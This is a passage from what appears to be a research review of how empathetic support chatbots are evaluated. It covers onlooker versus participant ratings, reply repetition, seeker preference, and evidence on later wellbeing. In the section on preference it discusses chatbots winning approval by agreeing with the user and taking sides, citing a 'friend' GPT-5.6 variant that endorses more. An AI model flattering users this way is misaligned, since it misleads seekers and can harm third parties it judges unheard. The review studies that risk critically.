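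The models are old, and the human conversations came from a different collection, so the gap may differ for current chatbots. Users were less willing to continue with chatbots that repeated themselves, but the correlation was modest (−0.29) and doesn't show that repetition was the cause.

Comparisons of single replies can't show whether a chatbot repeats itself from one message to the next. In *HEART*, a person wrote all the earlier supportive messages in each history, so no model has to follow its own previous reply. A chatbot that begins every message with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" could win on all 300 histories.

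### Onlookers and people in the conversation

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) had three onlookers read and rate each of the 1,920 conversations from *iEval*, in which people had acted out emotional situations with older chatbots. The onlookers' ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with those the participants had given, while GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.59.

Inconsistent ratings may explain much of the onlookers' weak correlation with participants (0.32), rather than their not having taken part in the conversation. The onlookers' Krippendorff's alpha for overall quality was only 0.11. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three such ratings has a reliability of 0.27, which limits its correlation with anything else to about 0.52. Dividing 0.32 by 0.52 gives an estimated correlation of 0.62 if the onlookers' ratings had no random error. If the researchers did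 average the three ratings, a larger group of onlookers might have matched the participants about as well as GPT-4 did.

Even reliable onlookers lack information that the participant has. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers held 695 conversations with a chatbot and rated the empathy of each reply. Their ratings varied widely from person to person and depended on expectations that weren't always visible in the text. A single poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the whole conversation. An LLM predicting the ratings on a five-level scale was right 49% of the time, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the workers' ratings.

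People in the conversation may also know that they are talking to a chatbot. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2024) analysed 155 conversations about news articles, 96 of them with chatbots whose messages began with "Bot:". Participants rated the chatbots as less empathetic than human partners but rated the chatbot conversations as better. A pairwise test of empathy alone would have missed the higher ratings for the chatbot conversations.

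The label probably wasn't the only reason for the low empathy ratings, since GPT-4o also rated the chatbots lower without being told which partners were chatbots. The wording of the questions may have mattered too. One asked whether the partner had "genuine empathy", and people can deny that a chatbot has any while still welcoming its replies. Almost all participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* regarded chatbot empathy as a simulation, and one said that users could know this and still find it comforting.

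### The defence of preference

Feeling heard is part of being supported, and the seeker is the best judge of whether they feel heard. Feeling less alone for an evening is valuable even if the seeker's life is no different a month later. In *Empathy on Demand*, people felt more heard (5.43 vs. 4.15) and better able to cope (5.45 vs. 3.83) after replies from LLMs than after replies from human experts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, over periods of up to a week, largely because users felt heard.

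Experts can also be wrong about what helps. Counsellors learn to reflect back what a client has said, and rubrics often reward it. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, combined 43 samples totalling 2,710 clients and found virtually no relation between the use of reflections and how well therapy went. They argue that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client's response matter more. This finding also counts against checklists that record only whether a supportive behaviour is present, including the one in *What Users Cannot See*.

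Agreeing with the user can be appropriate, as *What Users Cannot See* accepts. Someone who describes being cheated or abused may need to hear that it was wrong. A rater who reads only one side of a quarrel may know no better than the chatbot what really happened.

These are good reasons to count seekers' preferences, and Kumar and colleagues' finding that crowdworkers matched seekers' ratings better than experts also supports counting them. They are weaker reasons to reward agreement, because a chatbot can comfort someone without taking sides. The therapist version of GPT-5.6 was at least as soothing as the friend version and endorsed less. In the birthday example, the friend also has an interest in the outcome, but nobody asks which reply she prefers. Preference is therefore a poor guide when a reply judges someone else, though it is a reasonable one when only the seeker's feelings are at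 stake.

### Evidence about later wellbeing

The best evidence that judged empathy predicts lasting benefit comes from psychotherapy. *Empathy* (2011) pooled 59 samples totaling 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between a therapist's empathy and the outcome, close to the 0.28 in the later meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues. Ratings by clients and observers predicted outcomes better than therapists' own ratings did, so observers' judgments can have some validity. But these studies examined human therapists, who usually saw clients over many sessions, and clients who are already improving may rate their therapist more highly.

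There is much less evidence about chatbots. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, 13 people used three versions of an exercise coach over six weeks. They often rated the version without empathy as more engaging and useful, but their average daily steps increased more with the more empathetic versions. The study is too small to settle the matter, and step counts don't measure emotional wellbeing.

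Larger trials haven't isolated the effect of empathy. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that students given a wellbeing app gained in positive mood and sense of belonging compared with a control group. The app also encouraged them to do things such as express gratitude to others, so the gains can't be credited to empathetic replies. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a 28-day trial with 981 people, but it varied the chatbot's voice and the topic of conversation.

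None of these studies tests whether a chatbot that wins more pairwise comparisons leaves seekers better off weeks later. A direct test would randomly assign seekers to a higher-ranked or lower-ranked chatbot and measure their wellbeing after a month. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers could also record whether seekers who had fallen out with someone were speaking to that person again.
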